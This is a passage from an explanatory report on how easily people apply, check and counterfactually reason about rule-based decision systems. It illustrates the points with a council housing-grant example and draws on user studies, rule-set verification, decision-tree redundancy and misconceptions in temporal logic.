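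New concepts had a large effect partly because of the study's design. Participants needed every new concept to reach the answer, so each one added a step to their reasoning, but they could skim most of the extra lines. A definition that was irrelevant to the case would probably have a much smaller effect.

The researchers expected named concepts to help by keeping the other lines short, but people were faster with fewer, longer lines. Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. This result does not justify dropping definitions from regulations, because the 2019 experiment used each named concept only twice. A benefits code that uses "household" in fifty places would become far longer if it spelled out the definition each time. The names in the experiment were also arbitrary, with no natural link between, for example, coughing and windy weather.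 Lage and colleagues cite work by Schmid and others in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes made them faster.

None of these changes significantly affected accuracy in the 2019 study. In the medicine version of the 2018 study, accuracy fell slightly with more lines and rose slightly with more new concepts. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity make people slow down and concentrate. Both teams told participants to put accuracy before speed and removed those who failed the practice questions. A caseworker with a queue of applicants may not have the extra time, and may make mistakes instead.

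It is also unclear whether the figures hold for longer rule sets. If each line always added the same amount of time, a rule set of 100 lines would take between one and a half and six minutes longer than one of ten. Nobody in either study read more than about fifteen lines, so this calculation assumes that people neither lose their place nor give up.

### The effect of layout

Some of the reading time comes from the way the rules look on the page. In *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) gave 338 people a set of 18 rules about the risk of a disease, each with up to three conditions. They replaced attributes such as age with the names of minerals because participants in a pilot study had answered from what they already knew about diabetes.

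One group saw the rules as ordinary text. The other three saw them aligned, so that each mineral had its own column, with the values shown as words, as graphics or as both. For one type of question, participants had to find the most common prediction among the rules that matched a person with, say, high calcium. This took a little over 40 seconds on average with ordinary text, and alignment cut the time by about 19 seconds. Accuracy was close to 100% in all four groups. For a second type, participants were given a prediction and had to answer a question about the conditions. Alignment saved between 7 and 11 seconds here, again with almost no change in accuracy. Adding graphics to the aligned rules saved at most another 4 seconds.

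These questions concern patterns across several rules, so they don't directly test deciding a case. But deciding a case also begins with finding the rules that mention its attributes, and columns should help with that. An aligned rule set looks much like a decision table, the format that did best in the study by Huysmans and colleagues. In pilot studies, Lage and colleagues noticed that rules seemed easier to follow on separate lines than in paragraphs, and that printing conditions and results in different colours helped. An agency could make formatting changes like these without changing any decisions.

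### Working from memory

In all the studies so far, the rules stayed in view. Bin Rawshan and colleagues hid them in some trials. Their main experiment, with 340 participants and 27,600 trials, compared decision trees with weights, which are numbers the reader multiplies by a case's attributes before adding up the results. One group saw trees, another saw weights, and a third saw a random mixture.

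Each participant saw either wines or mushrooms, described by up to six attributes such as alcohol content or width. A neural network had sorted the wines by quality and the mushrooms by edibility, but the researchers labelled the results "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that knowing about poisonous mushrooms would not help. Participants made 40 predictions and learned after each one what the network had decided. They then did 40 counterfactual trials.

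People correctly predicted 78.7% of the mushroom results and 74.8% of the wine results when they could see the tree, but 63.9% of each when it was hidden. Guessing would give 50%. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. Which format was better depended on the material and on whether people could still see the tree or weights. People predicted mushroom results better with visible trees than with visible weights (78.7% against 65.6%), but wine results better with remembered weights than with remembered trees (72.3% against 63.9%). The researchers point out that the mushroom data contained more relationships that a weighted sum cannot capture, and that the mushroom tree was slightly smaller.

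These scores understate how well people read the trees, because the researchers marked predictions against the neural network, which the trees matched in only 90% of the test cases. If q is the share of trials in which a person follows the tree correctly, and people's slips have nothing to do with the tree's own errors, then

score = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q).

The second term is needed because someone who misreads the tree will be right when the tree is wrong. A score of 78.7% then corresponds to following the tree correctly in about 86% of trials, 74.8% to about 81%, and the 63.9% from memory to about 67%. People still did worse when the tree was hidden, but those who could see it read it fairly well.

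Bin Rawshan and colleagues had first asked 24 students to think aloud, to find out how people reason. When the students could see the decision tree, they started at the top and compared one value after another with the cut-offs. They tried to do the same from memory, but a single lapse could send them down the wrong branch. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the correct cut-off was 0.72, and another could not remember which attribute came next. When given weights, some students stopped calculating and instead remembered which attributes counted for which type.

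A full tree three tests deep has seven tests and eight end points. To know it by heart, a person must remember seven attributes, seven cut-offs and eight results, as well as where each belongs. With six weights, a person can get by on remembering six directions, such as "more alcohol points to Type 2". The advantage of the weights may therefore be that they remain useful when simplified. Someone who has to anticipate a system without looking things up needs this, but a caseworker with the rules on the desk does not.

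### Why some rules are harder to learn than others

Psychologists studied how people learn and remember logical rules long before research on explainable AI began. In *Learning and Memorization of Classifications*, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) used eight objects that differed in three yes/no features, such as large or small, black or white, and square or triangular. The experimenters divided the objects into two groups of four, and participants learned the division by guessing and being corrected. There are six possible types of division if those that differ only by swapping features or their values count as the same.

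The easiest type divided the objects by one feature, such as black against white. The next easiest depended on two features together. For instance, one group might contain black triangles and white squares, and the other group all the remaining objects. Three further types required attention to all three features and were harder, but about equally difficult. In the hardest type, changing any one feature of an object always moved it to the other group.

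Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning*, proposed a general explanation after testing 41 types of concept. A concept's difficulty was proportional to the length of the shortest logical formula that expresses it, where length is the number of times the formula mentions a feature. The three types described above compare as follows:

- "black" mentions one feature, so its length is 1;
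- "(black and triangular) or (white and square)" has a length of 4;
- the hardest type has a length of 10, because its shortest formula needs a version of the previous one for large objects and the opposite version for small objects.

Feldman's measure also applies to the housing grant. For households with savings under the limit, the rules amount to "low income and (rents or has a child)", with a length of 3. If the council instead wanted to help low-income households that rent or have a child, but not those that do both, the shortest version would be "low income and ((rents and has no child) or (does not rent and has a child))", with a length of 5. By this measure the second policy is harder to learn, although both use the same three facts about a household.

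The participants in these experiments had to discover the rule, but the reader of a transparent system can look it up. With the text in view, deciding a case under the second policy takes three simple checks. Feldman's result is therefore a better guide to what people will remember after they put the rules away. It also suggests why the number of written rules is a poor measure of difficulty. R1 and R3 both mention low income, and a reader who notices this can remember them as one shorter idea.

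### Asking what would change the decision

A reader can predict a decision by working through the rules once. To find a change that would reverse the decision, the reader typically has to try possible changes one at a time, working through the rules again for each, until one succeeds.

By default, the housing rules refuse a homeowner who has a low income, no child and savings under the limit. Moving into rented housing would satisfy R1, and having a child would satisfy R3, so two of the four possible changes would lead to a grant. If the person's income were not low, none of the four changes would work, because R1 and R3 would each have two unmet conditions. A reader can find this out by trying all four changes or by working backwards from the rules that give a grant.

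Even when Lage and colleagues told participants which change to consider, correct answers to counterfactual questions took about 9 to 21 seconds longer than correct predictions, depending on the experiment. Participants also got these questions right less often. In the experiments on length, the odds of a right answer were 18 to 24% of the odds for a prediction. If people got 95% of predictions right, for example, they would get roughly 80% of the counterfactual questions right. Accuracy clearly dropped, even though a yes/no question is easier to guess than a choice from a list.

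People also struggle when they have to choose the change. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues, 2025) uses a scenario in which five friends have each rated ten restaurants from 1 to 5, and a system chooses where they eat next, ignoring places they have already visited. For some of the 271 participants, the system picked the restaurant with the highest total rating. For others, it picked the one whose lowest rating was highest, and for others still, the one with the most ratings above 3.

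After six practice rounds, participants answered two questions of each of three kinds. The ranges below cover groups that received different explanations.

| Task | Correct | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the choice | 73–81% | 48–59 seconds |
| Find a change that alters the choice | 52–54% | 112–114 seconds |
| Say whether a stated choice is correct | 82–91% | 37–40 seconds |

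Counterfactual questions took about twice as long as predictions, and people got barely half of them right. Waterschoot and colleagues suggest this is because participants had to make several predictions in a row. The high scores for checking a stated choice are partly due to guessing, since those questions had only two possible answers and the others had at least four.

In this study, participants checked an answer faster than they predicted one, but Lage and colleagues found the reverse. Their participants could pick an easy prediction from several acceptable ones, whereas here only one restaurant was correct. Whether starting from a proposed answer helps a reviewer may therefore depend on how many answers the rules allow.

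Explanations made no significant difference in the restaurant study, but this is weak evidence against written rules. One group got no explanation and had to infer the rule from the practice rounds. The others got a one-sentence explanation, with or without a chart. For the rule about the lowest rating, the explanation was that no group member had "a real problem" with the restaurant, which is not enough to calculate the system's choice.

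The lowest counterfactual scores come from a study by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, in which participants had to choose an attribute and decide how much to change it. For wines, people who had seen the tree succeeded in 26.8% of trials, compared with 43.6% for those who had seen weights. For mushrooms, the formats did not differ significantly. Participants got no feedback in this part of the experiment.

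The mismatch between the trees and the neural network matters more here than it did for predictions, because an attempt counted as a success only if the network's decision changed. A person could read the tree correctly, move a value just past the cut-off, and still fail because the network's decision changed at a different value. People who had seen trees did make smaller changes than people who had seen weights.

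The researchers fitted a program to people's answers to simulate a reader. When this simulated reader tried to cross a cut-off in the visible wine tree, the tree's result changed 61% of the time, but the network's decision changed only 33% of the time. For mushrooms, the figures were 69% and 49%. These figures come from a simulation rather than from people, but they suggest that many failures in the experiment came from the trees.

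Guesswork also seems to have been common. The program estimated that people who had seen trees repeated a change from an earlier trial about 43% of the time, whether or not it suited the new case. Some students in the think-aloud study described doing this, including one who went back to "the previous strategy of increasing the alcohol value". Their accounts show that the habit is real, but the program inferred its frequency, which nobody observed directly.

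A transparent rule-based system applies its written rules directly, with no hidden network that could give a different result, so an applicant can work out from the rules which change would alter the decision. The applicant can still make mistakes. Crossing one cut-off in a decision tree leads to a different branch, but that branch may end in the same result, so the applicant has to follow it to the end.

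## Why checking a whole rule set is harder than applying it

A person applying rules has to work out the result for one case, such as whether this applicant gets the housing grant. Checking the rules takes more work because it covers every case they allow, for example to find out whether anyone with large savings could get the grant. That work grows quickly as the system gets bigger.

### The housing grant in all sixteen cases

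The grant's four yes/no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers. The table groups these combinations by the rules that apply to them. The last three columns show what happens if the council turns the rules into a list, where the first rule that applies determines the outcome.

| Household | Cases | Rules that apply | Order R1, R2, R3 | R2 first | Order R1, R3, R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
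| Savings under the limit, low income, and rents or has a child | 3 | R1, R3 or both | grant | grant | grant |
| Savings under the limit, all others | 5 | none | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Savings over the limit, low income, rents, no child | 1 | R1 and R2 | grant | refuse | grant |
| Savings over the limit, low income, rents, child | 1 | R1, R2 and R3 | grant | refuse | grant |
| Savings over the limit, low income, does not rent, child | 1 | R2 and R3 | refuse | refuse | grant |
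| Savings over the limit, all others | 5 | R2 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| **Cases granted** | | | **5** | **3** | **6** |

As an unordered set, the rules lead to payment in three cases, refusal under R2 alone in five, and refusal by default in another five. The remaining three cases are conflicts, where R2 leads to refusal but R1 or R3 leads to payment, and the rules don't specify which result should take priority.

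Putting the rules in order settles it, but different orders produce different policies. In the order R1, R3, R2, the savings rule has no effect, because every household that reaches R2 would be refused by default anyway. Yet anyone reading the list would think the grant had a savings limit. Two orders can also grant the same number of cases but not the same ones. The orders R1, R2, R3 and R3, R2, R1 both grant five, but the second pays the homeowner with a child and large savings instead of the childless tenant with large savings.

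Suppose the council wants to be sure that no one with savings over the limit gets the grant. In the order R1, R2, R3, the rules don't guarantee this, even though the list contains the line "if savings are over the limit, refuse". A childless tenant with a low income and savings over the limit gets the grant under R1 before R2 is applied. One such case is enough to refute the claim, but to confirm it, a reviewer would have to rule out a grant in all eight cases with savings over the limit.

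Only R1 comes before R2, so the reviewer can take a shortcut and ask only whether a household can satisfy R1 and also have large savings. Answering this takes a few seconds, but the reviewer has to think of the question first. A caseworker doesn't have to think of a question, because each applicant arrives with a particular set of facts.

Trying out a few examples is less reliable. With the rules in the order R1, R2, R3, two of the 16 cases go against the council's intention, and a reviewer who tests four of them at random will miss both 55% of the time. Real applications may be even less help. If few low-income households have large savings, the office could make correct decisions for years before the fault shows up.

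### How the work grows

A rule set with n yes/no questions has 2ⁿ possible cases, so ten questions give 1,024 cases and twenty give 1,048,576. At a minute per case, a reviewer would need about 17 hours to check the ten-question system and two years without a break to check the twenty-question one. Deciding one application under the larger system still takes at most twenty answers and one pass through the rules.

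The number of comparisons grows more slowly if we compare rules instead of cases. A set of r rules contains r(r − 1)/2 pairs, so the housing grant has three pairs and a set of 175 rules has 15,225. Each comparison can be easy. Two rules made of conditions joined by "and" can apply to the same case unless a condition in one contradicts a condition in the other, or some outside fact rules the combination out. R1 and R2 have no attribute in common, so their conditions can't contradict each other, and some household must satisfy both.

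Comparing rules in pairs does not reveal every fault, however. To find out whether the rules leave any case uncovered, a reviewer has to consider all of them together.

### Conflicts, gaps and redundancy

Siala and colleagues turn these checks into exact questions about whether a certain kind of case can exist. Let Lᵢ stand for all the conditions of rule i, and B for background knowledge, the facts that hold in every possible case. ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". A formula is satisfiable if at least one case makes it true.

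Two rules with different results **conflict** if some possible case meets the conditions of both, which means that B ∧ Lᵢ ∧ Lⱼ is satisfiable. A low-income tenant with large savings is such a case for R1 and R2.

The rules leave a **gap** if some possible case matches none of them, like the couple whose income is not low. This happens when B ∧ ¬L₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Lᵣ is satisfiable, and the default then has to decide the case.

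A rule is **redundant** if every case that meets its conditions also meets those of another rule with the same result. The check searches for a case that satisfies B and Lᵢ but none of the other rules with that result. If no such case exists, the rule is redundant. R3 is not redundant, because a low-income homeowner with a child satisfies R3 but not R1. A new rule granting low-income tenants with a child would be redundant, because R1 already covers them.

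**Redundant condition.** A condition is redundant if deleting it from its rule makes no difference. Siala and colleagues prove that this can happen in only two ways:

- The redundancy is local if the rule's other conditions, together with B, already guarantee the condition. MYCIN's rule about alcoholics over 17 is an example, if one accepts the assumption that children are not alcoholics.
- The redundancy is global if the condition excludes only cases that another rule with the same result picks up. Suppose R3 applied only to low-income households with a child that do not rent. The words "do not rent" would be redundant, because R1 grants the tenants they exclude.

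Global redundancy is more likely to mislead than local redundancy. Someone who read only the altered R3 would conclude that a family loses the grant by moving into rented housing. Local redundancy usually just makes a rule longer, and it can serve a practical purpose, as MYCIN's age condition did.

All these checks depend on B, which somebody has to supply. If the council defined "low income" so that nobody with large savings could qualify, the three conflicts in the housing grant would disappear without any change to the rules. Deleting a redundant rule is certain to be harmless only if the rules have no conflicts. In a system that settles conflicts by counting each rule as a vote, deleting a redundant rule removes a vote and can change the decision.

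### A mistake in a four-rule example

Siala and colleagues illustrate their definitions with four rules about people:

1. If the person has a salary, a size other than 140, an age over 10, the colour blue and a weight over 80, the result is 1.
2. If the person has a salary and a size of 140, the result is 1.
3. If the person has a salary and a weight over 90, the result is 1.
4. If the person has a size over 120 and a weight under 85, the result is 0.

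In the background knowledge, people have a salary exactly when they are 18 or older, so the condition "age over 10" in rule 1 is locally redundant. The condition "a size other than 140" is globally redundant because rule 2 gives the same result to the people this condition excludes.

The paper also wrongly calls rule 3 redundant. Only rule 3 applies to a salaried adult with the colour red, a size of 130 and a weight of 95, because rule 1 requires blue, rule 2 requires a size of 140, and rule 4 requires a weight under 85. Without rule 3, this person would get no result, since the example includes no default. The claim would be true if rule 3 also required the colour blue.

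The conference copy of the paper by Siala and colleagues contains the same rules and the same claim. In the slides for their September 2025 talk, Siala and colleagues show the four rules again but use them only to illustrate the two redundant conditions. The slip does not affect the general definitions or the experiments, in which software did the checking. One slip is weak evidence of how often people make such mistakes, but it shows that specialists can misjudge a set of four short rules.

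### Conflicts and redundancy in learned rules

Siala and colleagues ran their checks on rules that widely used tools had learned from public datasets. Rule sets from Orange, a data analysis program, averaged 175 rules, with a little over two conditions per rule. About half the pairs of rules with different results conflicted. In rule sets from Boomer, which averaged 97 rules, 99% of such pairs conflicted.

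The Boomer result is less alarming than it sounds, because Boomer's rules are supposed to overlap. It uses boosting, a technique that adds up the contributions of many rules. Keeping rules short also naturally leads to conflicts, because two short rules often have no attribute in common. The council could remove every conflict from the housing grant by adding "and savings are under the limit" to R1 and R3, but the rules would then have seven conditions instead of five.

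The percentage of pairs that conflict can be much higher than the percentage of cases affected. In the housing grant, R2 conflicts with both R1 and R3, so every pair with different results conflicts, but only three of the 16 cases are affected. The percentages for Orange and Boomer may also be too high, because they may include conflicts that arise only in impossible cases. The researchers generated the background knowledge automatically, one attribute at a time, so it excluded a length that was both 17 and over 30, but not impossible combinations of different attributes, such as a large salary for someone who is unemployed.

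A large rule set can contain many conflicts even if only a small percentage of its rule pairs conflict. The researchers also tested Anchors, a method that explains a black box's decisions by giving a rule for each one. Anchors gave 597 rules for a neural network that predicted whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. Only 3.6% of the pairs of rules with different predictions conflicted, but that was still 3,212 conflicts. In one example from the slides, a rule predicts a low income for people aged 28 or under who work in the private sector, have an occupation classed as "other" and have no capital gains or losses. Another predicts a high income for married people with a master's degree, and some people fit both descriptions.

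Decision trees have no conflicts, but many of their conditions are redundant. The analysis finished for 175 classification trees from scikit-learn, a standard programming library, and the researchers found globally redundant conditions in all of them. On average, a third of the conditions in these trees were globally redundant. A second tool, which searches for the best possible tree instead of building one step by step, produced trees with less redundancy. Of its 177 classification trees, 135 had globally redundant conditions, and in those trees an average of 10% of the conditions were globally redundant.

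Local redundancy was common in trees too, for example where a path tests whether a value is below 10 and later whether it is below 5. Entirely redundant rules were less common. The researchers found them in 16 of the 127 Orange rule sets and 42 of the 180 Boomer rule sets, although the analysis timed out on a few in each group.

### The smallest sufficient reason

These faults also affect what a person can learn from a single decision. Suppose the council checks the rules in the order R1, R2, R3, and a homeowner with a low income, a child and small savings gets the grant. Someone who works through the list could say that R1 did not apply because the household does not rent, R2 did not apply because its savings are small, and R3 applied because it has a low income and a child. Of these four facts, the first is irrelevant, because the household would also have received the grant as a tenant.

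A minimal sufficient reason leaves out such facts. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev define it as a set of facts about a case that meets two requirements. The facts must guarantee the result, whatever the other attributes are. And the set must stop guaranteeing it if any one of the facts is removed. If v is the case, κ is the system's decision and X is a set of attributes, the first requirement is

for every case x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v).

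For the homeowner, the minimal reason is a low income, a child and savings under the limit. For the couple refused by default, it is that their income is not low. The couple's reason is not written in any rule, so a reader has to infer it from the fact that both rules that grant money require a low income.

A case can have several minimal reasons. If the homeowner's family rented instead, one reason would be that they have a low income and rent, and another would be that they have a low income, a child and small savings. Any change that reverses a decision, like those discussed earlier, has to break every minimal reason. This family would lose the grant if their income rose, since both reasons include low income. Moving out of rented housing would break only the first reason, so they would keep the grant unless they also exceeded the savings limit or no longer had a child in the household.

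Siala and colleagues prove that if a rule set contains no conflicts and no redundancy, readers can take a minimal reason directly from the rule that applied. Their experiments suggest that few learned rule sets meet both conditions.

### Irrelevant conditions in decision trees

*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) shows that the path through a decision tree, which people often treat as the explanation for a decision, can contain many irrelevant conditions. One of its examples is a tree for tic-tac-toe, built by a method designed to produce small, interpretable trees. One path tests five features, but the values of two of them guarantee the result, so the tree gives the same answer for all eight combinations of values of the other three.

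The housing grant has the same problem. Suppose the council puts R2 first and draws the result as a tree that asks about savings, then income, then renting, then children, and stops as soon as the result is certain. The tree has five paths:

| Path | Result | Minimal reason |
|---|---|---|
| Savings over the limit | refuse | savings over the limit |
| Savings under, income not low | refuse | income not low |
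| Savings under, low income, rents | grant | all three conditions |
| Savings under, low income, does not rent, child | grant | savings under, low income, child |
| Savings under, low income, does not rent, no child | refuse | does not rent, no child |

Three of the five paths contain something irrelevant. On the second, a refused applicant could think that having small savings counted against them.

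Izza and colleagues found irrelevant conditions on 55 to 75% of the paths in published trees that were meant to be optimal and sparse. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), an earlier paper by the same group, describes a textbook tree with only two tests in which one of the three paths also has an irrelevant condition.

Better learning algorithms can't always prevent a decision tree's paths from including unnecessary conditions. Izza and colleagues prove this with a rule that gives a positive result if at least one of m statements is true. For example, a hardship fund might pay anyone who meets at least one of ten criteria. A tree has to check the criteria one at a time, and can stop early only if one is met. For someone who meets only the last criterion, the path has ten conditions, but the minimal reason for the payment is just the last one. Reordering the criteria only changes which applicant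 has the long path. With m criteria, the longest path to a payment is always m times as long as the minimal reason.

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable, if being interpretable means giving short explanations. That definition matters because a caseworker can easily follow a path with irrelevant conditions and still reach the right decision. The irrelevant conditions are a problem for people who want to know why they were refused or what to change. They give the example of a physician, whom irrelevant conditions might distract from the symptoms that matter. The study measured redundancy in trees but not its effect on readers.

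### Why rule lists are harder than trees

For a decision tree, a computer can find a minimal reason quickly. It starts with all the conditions on the path to the result and removes them one at a time. After each removal, it checks whether the remaining conditions still rule out every path to a different result, and puts the condition back if they don't. Each check is simple because a path is a series of conditions joined by "and", and the size of the tree limits the number of paths.

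A case can reach the same line of a rule list in many ways. It reaches the tenth line only if it fails the first nine, and it can fail each of them on any condition. For example, a household fails R1 if its income is not low or if it does not rent. Each earlier line adds another set of alternatives like this, and a single case must meet at least one from every set.

Finding such a case is the satisfiability problem, a standard example of a hard problem in computer science. Any satisfiability problem can be written as a rule list. Suppose the problem is to make many statements like "a or b or c" true together. For each statement, the list gets a line that refuses any case where every part of the statement is false, such as "if not a, not b and not c, refuse". The last line is "otherwise, grant". The list can then grant something only if all the statements can be true together. So even checking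 whether a list ever grants anything can be as hard as the satisfiability problem.

Testing whether a set of facts is a reason for a rule list's result raises the same difficulty, because it means looking for a case that shares those facts but gets a different result. Siala and colleagues note that finding a minimal reason in a list is NP-hard. No known method solves an NP-hard problem quickly on every input, and in the worst case the time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

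### Whether worst cases matter for small systems

A council's rules may be far easier to check than the worst case. The housing grant's rules clearly are, because the council can list all 16 cases on one page. They also have no more than two yes/no conditions each, and for rules like that a computer can quickly find out whether any case can reach a given line, however long the list is.

Computers can often analyse larger systems too. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev acknowledge that programs can find minimal reasons efficiently in practice for several kinds of rule-based model, and consider this a good reason to use such models. *Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026) reports that modern solvers can explain fairly complex combinations of many trees, although the problem is hard in theory. In experiments by Siala and colleagues, finding all the conflicts in an Orange rule set took an average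 of 76 seconds when the analysis finished within the one-hour limit.

The same 2026 paper says that proposals to use interpretable models instead of complex ones have been "largely discredited". The complexity results don't justify a claim that strong. They show that people can't always read a minimal reason off the rules, but a simple model still makes it easier for software to find one.

The council's reply applies to computers, but a person checking rules by hand struggles with much smaller rule sets. A program can easily check all 1,024 combinations of answers to ten yes/no questions, while the reviewer would need 17 hours at a minute per case. Complexity theory doesn't predict how people will do with three or four rules, because a problem that small can be solved completely. People make errors at that size for other reasons, such as not thinking of the right question. Participants in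 the experiment by Siu and colleagues often misjudged rule sets that a computer could check easily.

### Readable rules that add up to an unreadable score

Adding up weights, as RuleFit does, is another way to resolve conflicts. Suppose the housing grant gives 2 points for R1, 1 point for R3 and −2 points for R2, and pays households with a total above zero. A low-income tenant with large savings and no child gets 2 − 2 = 0 points and is refused. The same tenant with a child gets 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 point and is paid. This system grants four cases, and no ordering of the rules grants exactly four. The rules' conditions are unchanged, but R2 no longer means that everyone with large savings is refused.

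Krishnamoorthy examined systems of this kind in August 2026. Besides the two opposing rules described earlier, the RuleFit model for a dataset of crabs had seven rules about the same two attributes with different cut-offs. In ten pairs of these rules, one rule covered only cases that the other also covered. In one pair, the narrower rule had a weight of −0.87 and the broader rule −0.11, so together they added −0.98 to the score of a crab covered by both. Someone who read only one of the two rules would misjudge how those measurements affect the score.

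FIGS and SIRUS have the same problem as RuleFit. FIGS adds up the results of several small trees. In a hepatitis dataset, it gave patients +0.192 for one combination of bilirubin and albumin values, and gave almost the same patients −0.022 for a slightly different combination. In SIRUS, each rule contributes one number when its conditions hold and another when they don't, so all ten rules in the models Krishnamoorthy examined affected every prediction.

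Krishnamoorthy counts the conditions used for one prediction separately from those a reviewer must read to audit the whole model. For a heart disease dataset, the reviewer would have to read an average of 1,247 conditions for XGBoost, a widely used method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and 64 for RuleFit. A reviewer could probably read 64 conditions in a few minutes, but would still have to work out which rules can apply together and whether their weights add up to the intended result.

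## Validating rules that govern behaviour over time

Under the housing rules, the decision on each application depends on facts that hold at one moment. Many systems also need rules about what happens over time, for example that a robot must never enter a certain room or that an office must answer every application. Anyone reviewing such rules has to consider every sequence of events they allow, and there can be far more sequences than single cases. A panel with three lights has 2³ = 8 possible states, but it can pass through 8⁵ = 32,768 different sequences of five states, and over a billion sequences of ten.

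### Always, eventually, next and until

Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about behaviour over time. Engineers use it to check hardware and software designs, and roboticists use it to specify what a robot should do. The standard version, linear temporal logic (LTL), describes a sequence of moments that starts now and never ends. It adds four operators to the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if". In the table, p and q are statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the red light is on".

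| Operator | Symbol | True if |
|---|---|---|
| always p | G p | p is true now and at every later moment |
| eventually p | F p | p is true now or at some later moment |
| next p | X p | p is true at the next moment |
| p until q | p U q | q is true now or at some later moment, and p is true at every moment before that |

Suppose the council adopts the rule

always (applied → eventually decided).

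Read aloud, this means "at every moment, if a household applies, the office decides at that moment or later". Here are two sequences to test it on:

- A household applies in week 1, the office decides in week 3, and nothing else ever happens.
- A household applies in week 1, the office decides in week 2, the household applies again in week 3, and nothing else ever happens.

The first sequence obeys the rule, but the second breaks it because no decision follows the application in week 3. If the council left out the word "always", the second sequence would pass too, because the formula would then cover only an application made in week 1.

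The rule also sets no deadline, so a decision after forty years would satisfy it. Signal temporal logic (STL), a related language, can express time limits and measured quantities, so the council could use it to require a decision within eight weeks.

### Reading formulas and writing them

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how well people understand LTL. Two of them had attended a talk on robot planning where the speaker made a mistake in a short introduction to the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The study ran in four rounds over two years. Participants translated formulas into English ("reading") and English sentences into formulas ("writing"), and judged whether a given sequence obeyed a formula.

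| Round | Participants | Task | Reading errors | Writing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2020) | 90 students | wrote questions and answered each other's | – | – |
| 2 (2021) | 57 students | 19 questions about three coloured lights | 23% | 47% |
| 3 (2021) | 29 researchers | 9 questions drawn from round 2 | 15% | 28% |
| 4 (2022) | 11 students | 19 questions about a locomotive, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

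The students were taking an applied logic course at an American university, and the researchers had all seen LTL before. Round 1 was for finding promising questions, since experts who write a test tend to overlook what learners find hard. In Round 4, participants explained their reasoning as they worked, which helped separate misconceptions from slips.

The word "until" caused some of the most common misconceptions. The formula "p until q" requires q to happen at some point. If the council writes "paid until moved out", a household that stays in its home and gets the grant for ever violates the formula. About half the students in round 2, nine of the eleven in round 4 and two researchers missed this requirement. Others thought that p has to stop when q begins, a reading that everyday English encourages. In their talk *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) give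 the example of a robot whose motor is on until it reaches its destination. A listener expects the motor to switch off on arrival, but the formula "on until arrived" allows it to keep running.

When people wrote formulas, their most common error was to leave out an "always", like the one in the council's rule about applications. Every writing question in every round had at least one answer with this error. People also assumed a missing "always" when reading formulas. The formula "red → next next next red" applies only to the first moment, but some people thought it applied whenever the red light was on.

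Another error shows how a formula can look right and still allow the wrong behaviour. Participants had to write that the red light is on in exactly one state. The equivalent for the council would be a hardship payment that each household receives exactly once. A tempting formula is

eventually (paid and next always not paid).

This allows more than one payment, although it seems to limit the household to one. A household that receives money in weeks 1, 2 and 3 satisfies it, because week 3 has a payment and no later week does. The council needs "not paid until (paid and next always not paid)", which also rules out earlier payments. Four of the researchers' answers and those of 15 students mistakenly allowed earlier payments.

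Some errors came from the notation. The round 2 students used Electrum, a language in which the word for "next" was "after". Several of them wrote it between two statements, as in English. Electrum accepted the result because it treated a space between two terms as an "and", but the formula did not mean what the student intended. After Greenman and colleagues reported the problem, Electrum's maintainers agreed to change how the language treats spaces.

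The writing figures somewhat overstate misunderstanding. In round 2, 18 of the 285 written formulas correctly expressed a reasonable reading of the English that the researchers had not intended, and counting these as correct would lower the error rate from 47% to about 41%. The reading figures may understate misunderstanding, because a participant could translate "red until green" as "red is on until green is on" without knowing what "until" means in LTL. Questions that ask participants to judge sequences avoid this problem. In round 2, the researchers found a misconception behind 64 of the 513 answers to those questions (12%). Of these 64 answers, 29 concerned an "until" whose second part never happened.

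### Finite sequences, tutoring and a well-taught class

In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, the same group (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) later studied a version of the logic for sequences that end, as a robot's task or a benefit claim does. They tested two classes of students on this version, along with researchers from a symposium devoted to it and some of their colleagues. They also tested beginners on ordinary LTL after they read a textbook and again after a lecture. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

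| Task | Students, 2023 | Students, 2024 | Researchers | Beginners, textbook only | Beginners, after lecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a sequence | 2% | 3% | 8% | 27% | 20% |
| Put a formula into English | 16% | 16% | 20% | 48% | 39% |
| Write a formula | 21% | 25% | 34% | 66% | 63% |

The groups answered different selections of questions, so comparing the columns does not show which group understood the logic best. The researchers also had only 15 minutes at the symposium, although more than half finished later. But every group did best at judging a single sequence and worst at writing a formula.

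Whether a sequence ends can change the meaning of a formula. For example, "always (red → next (not red and next red))" requires every red light to be off one step later and on again two steps later. Each red light therefore requires another, so a sequence that ends cannot contain a red light. Seven respondents described the formula without noticing this, such as by saying that the sequence needs at least three states.

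The 2023 students also provide the best evidence that people can learn LTL. After one lecture, they answered 92% of the questions correctly on the test from the earlier study. The round 2 students had scored roughly 75% on largely the same questions, across the three tasks combined. The 2023 students had chosen an advanced course on building software agents from temporal logic, so they were probably keen and well prepared, but their result still shows that high error rates are not inevitable.

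The group has turned its list of misconceptions into a free online tutor. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) explains how the tutor writes multiple-choice questions. It generates a correct formula, then creates wrong answers by changing the formula to match known misconceptions, for example by deleting an "always". A learner's wrong answer therefore suggests what they misunderstood, and the tutor adjusts later questions to address it. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% wrong. The most common problem, a missing or imagined "always", accounted for 29% of the wrong answers. These figures show that the misconceptions also occur outside the original classes, but they don't show whether the tutor corrects them.

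### Earlier evidence from the Z notation

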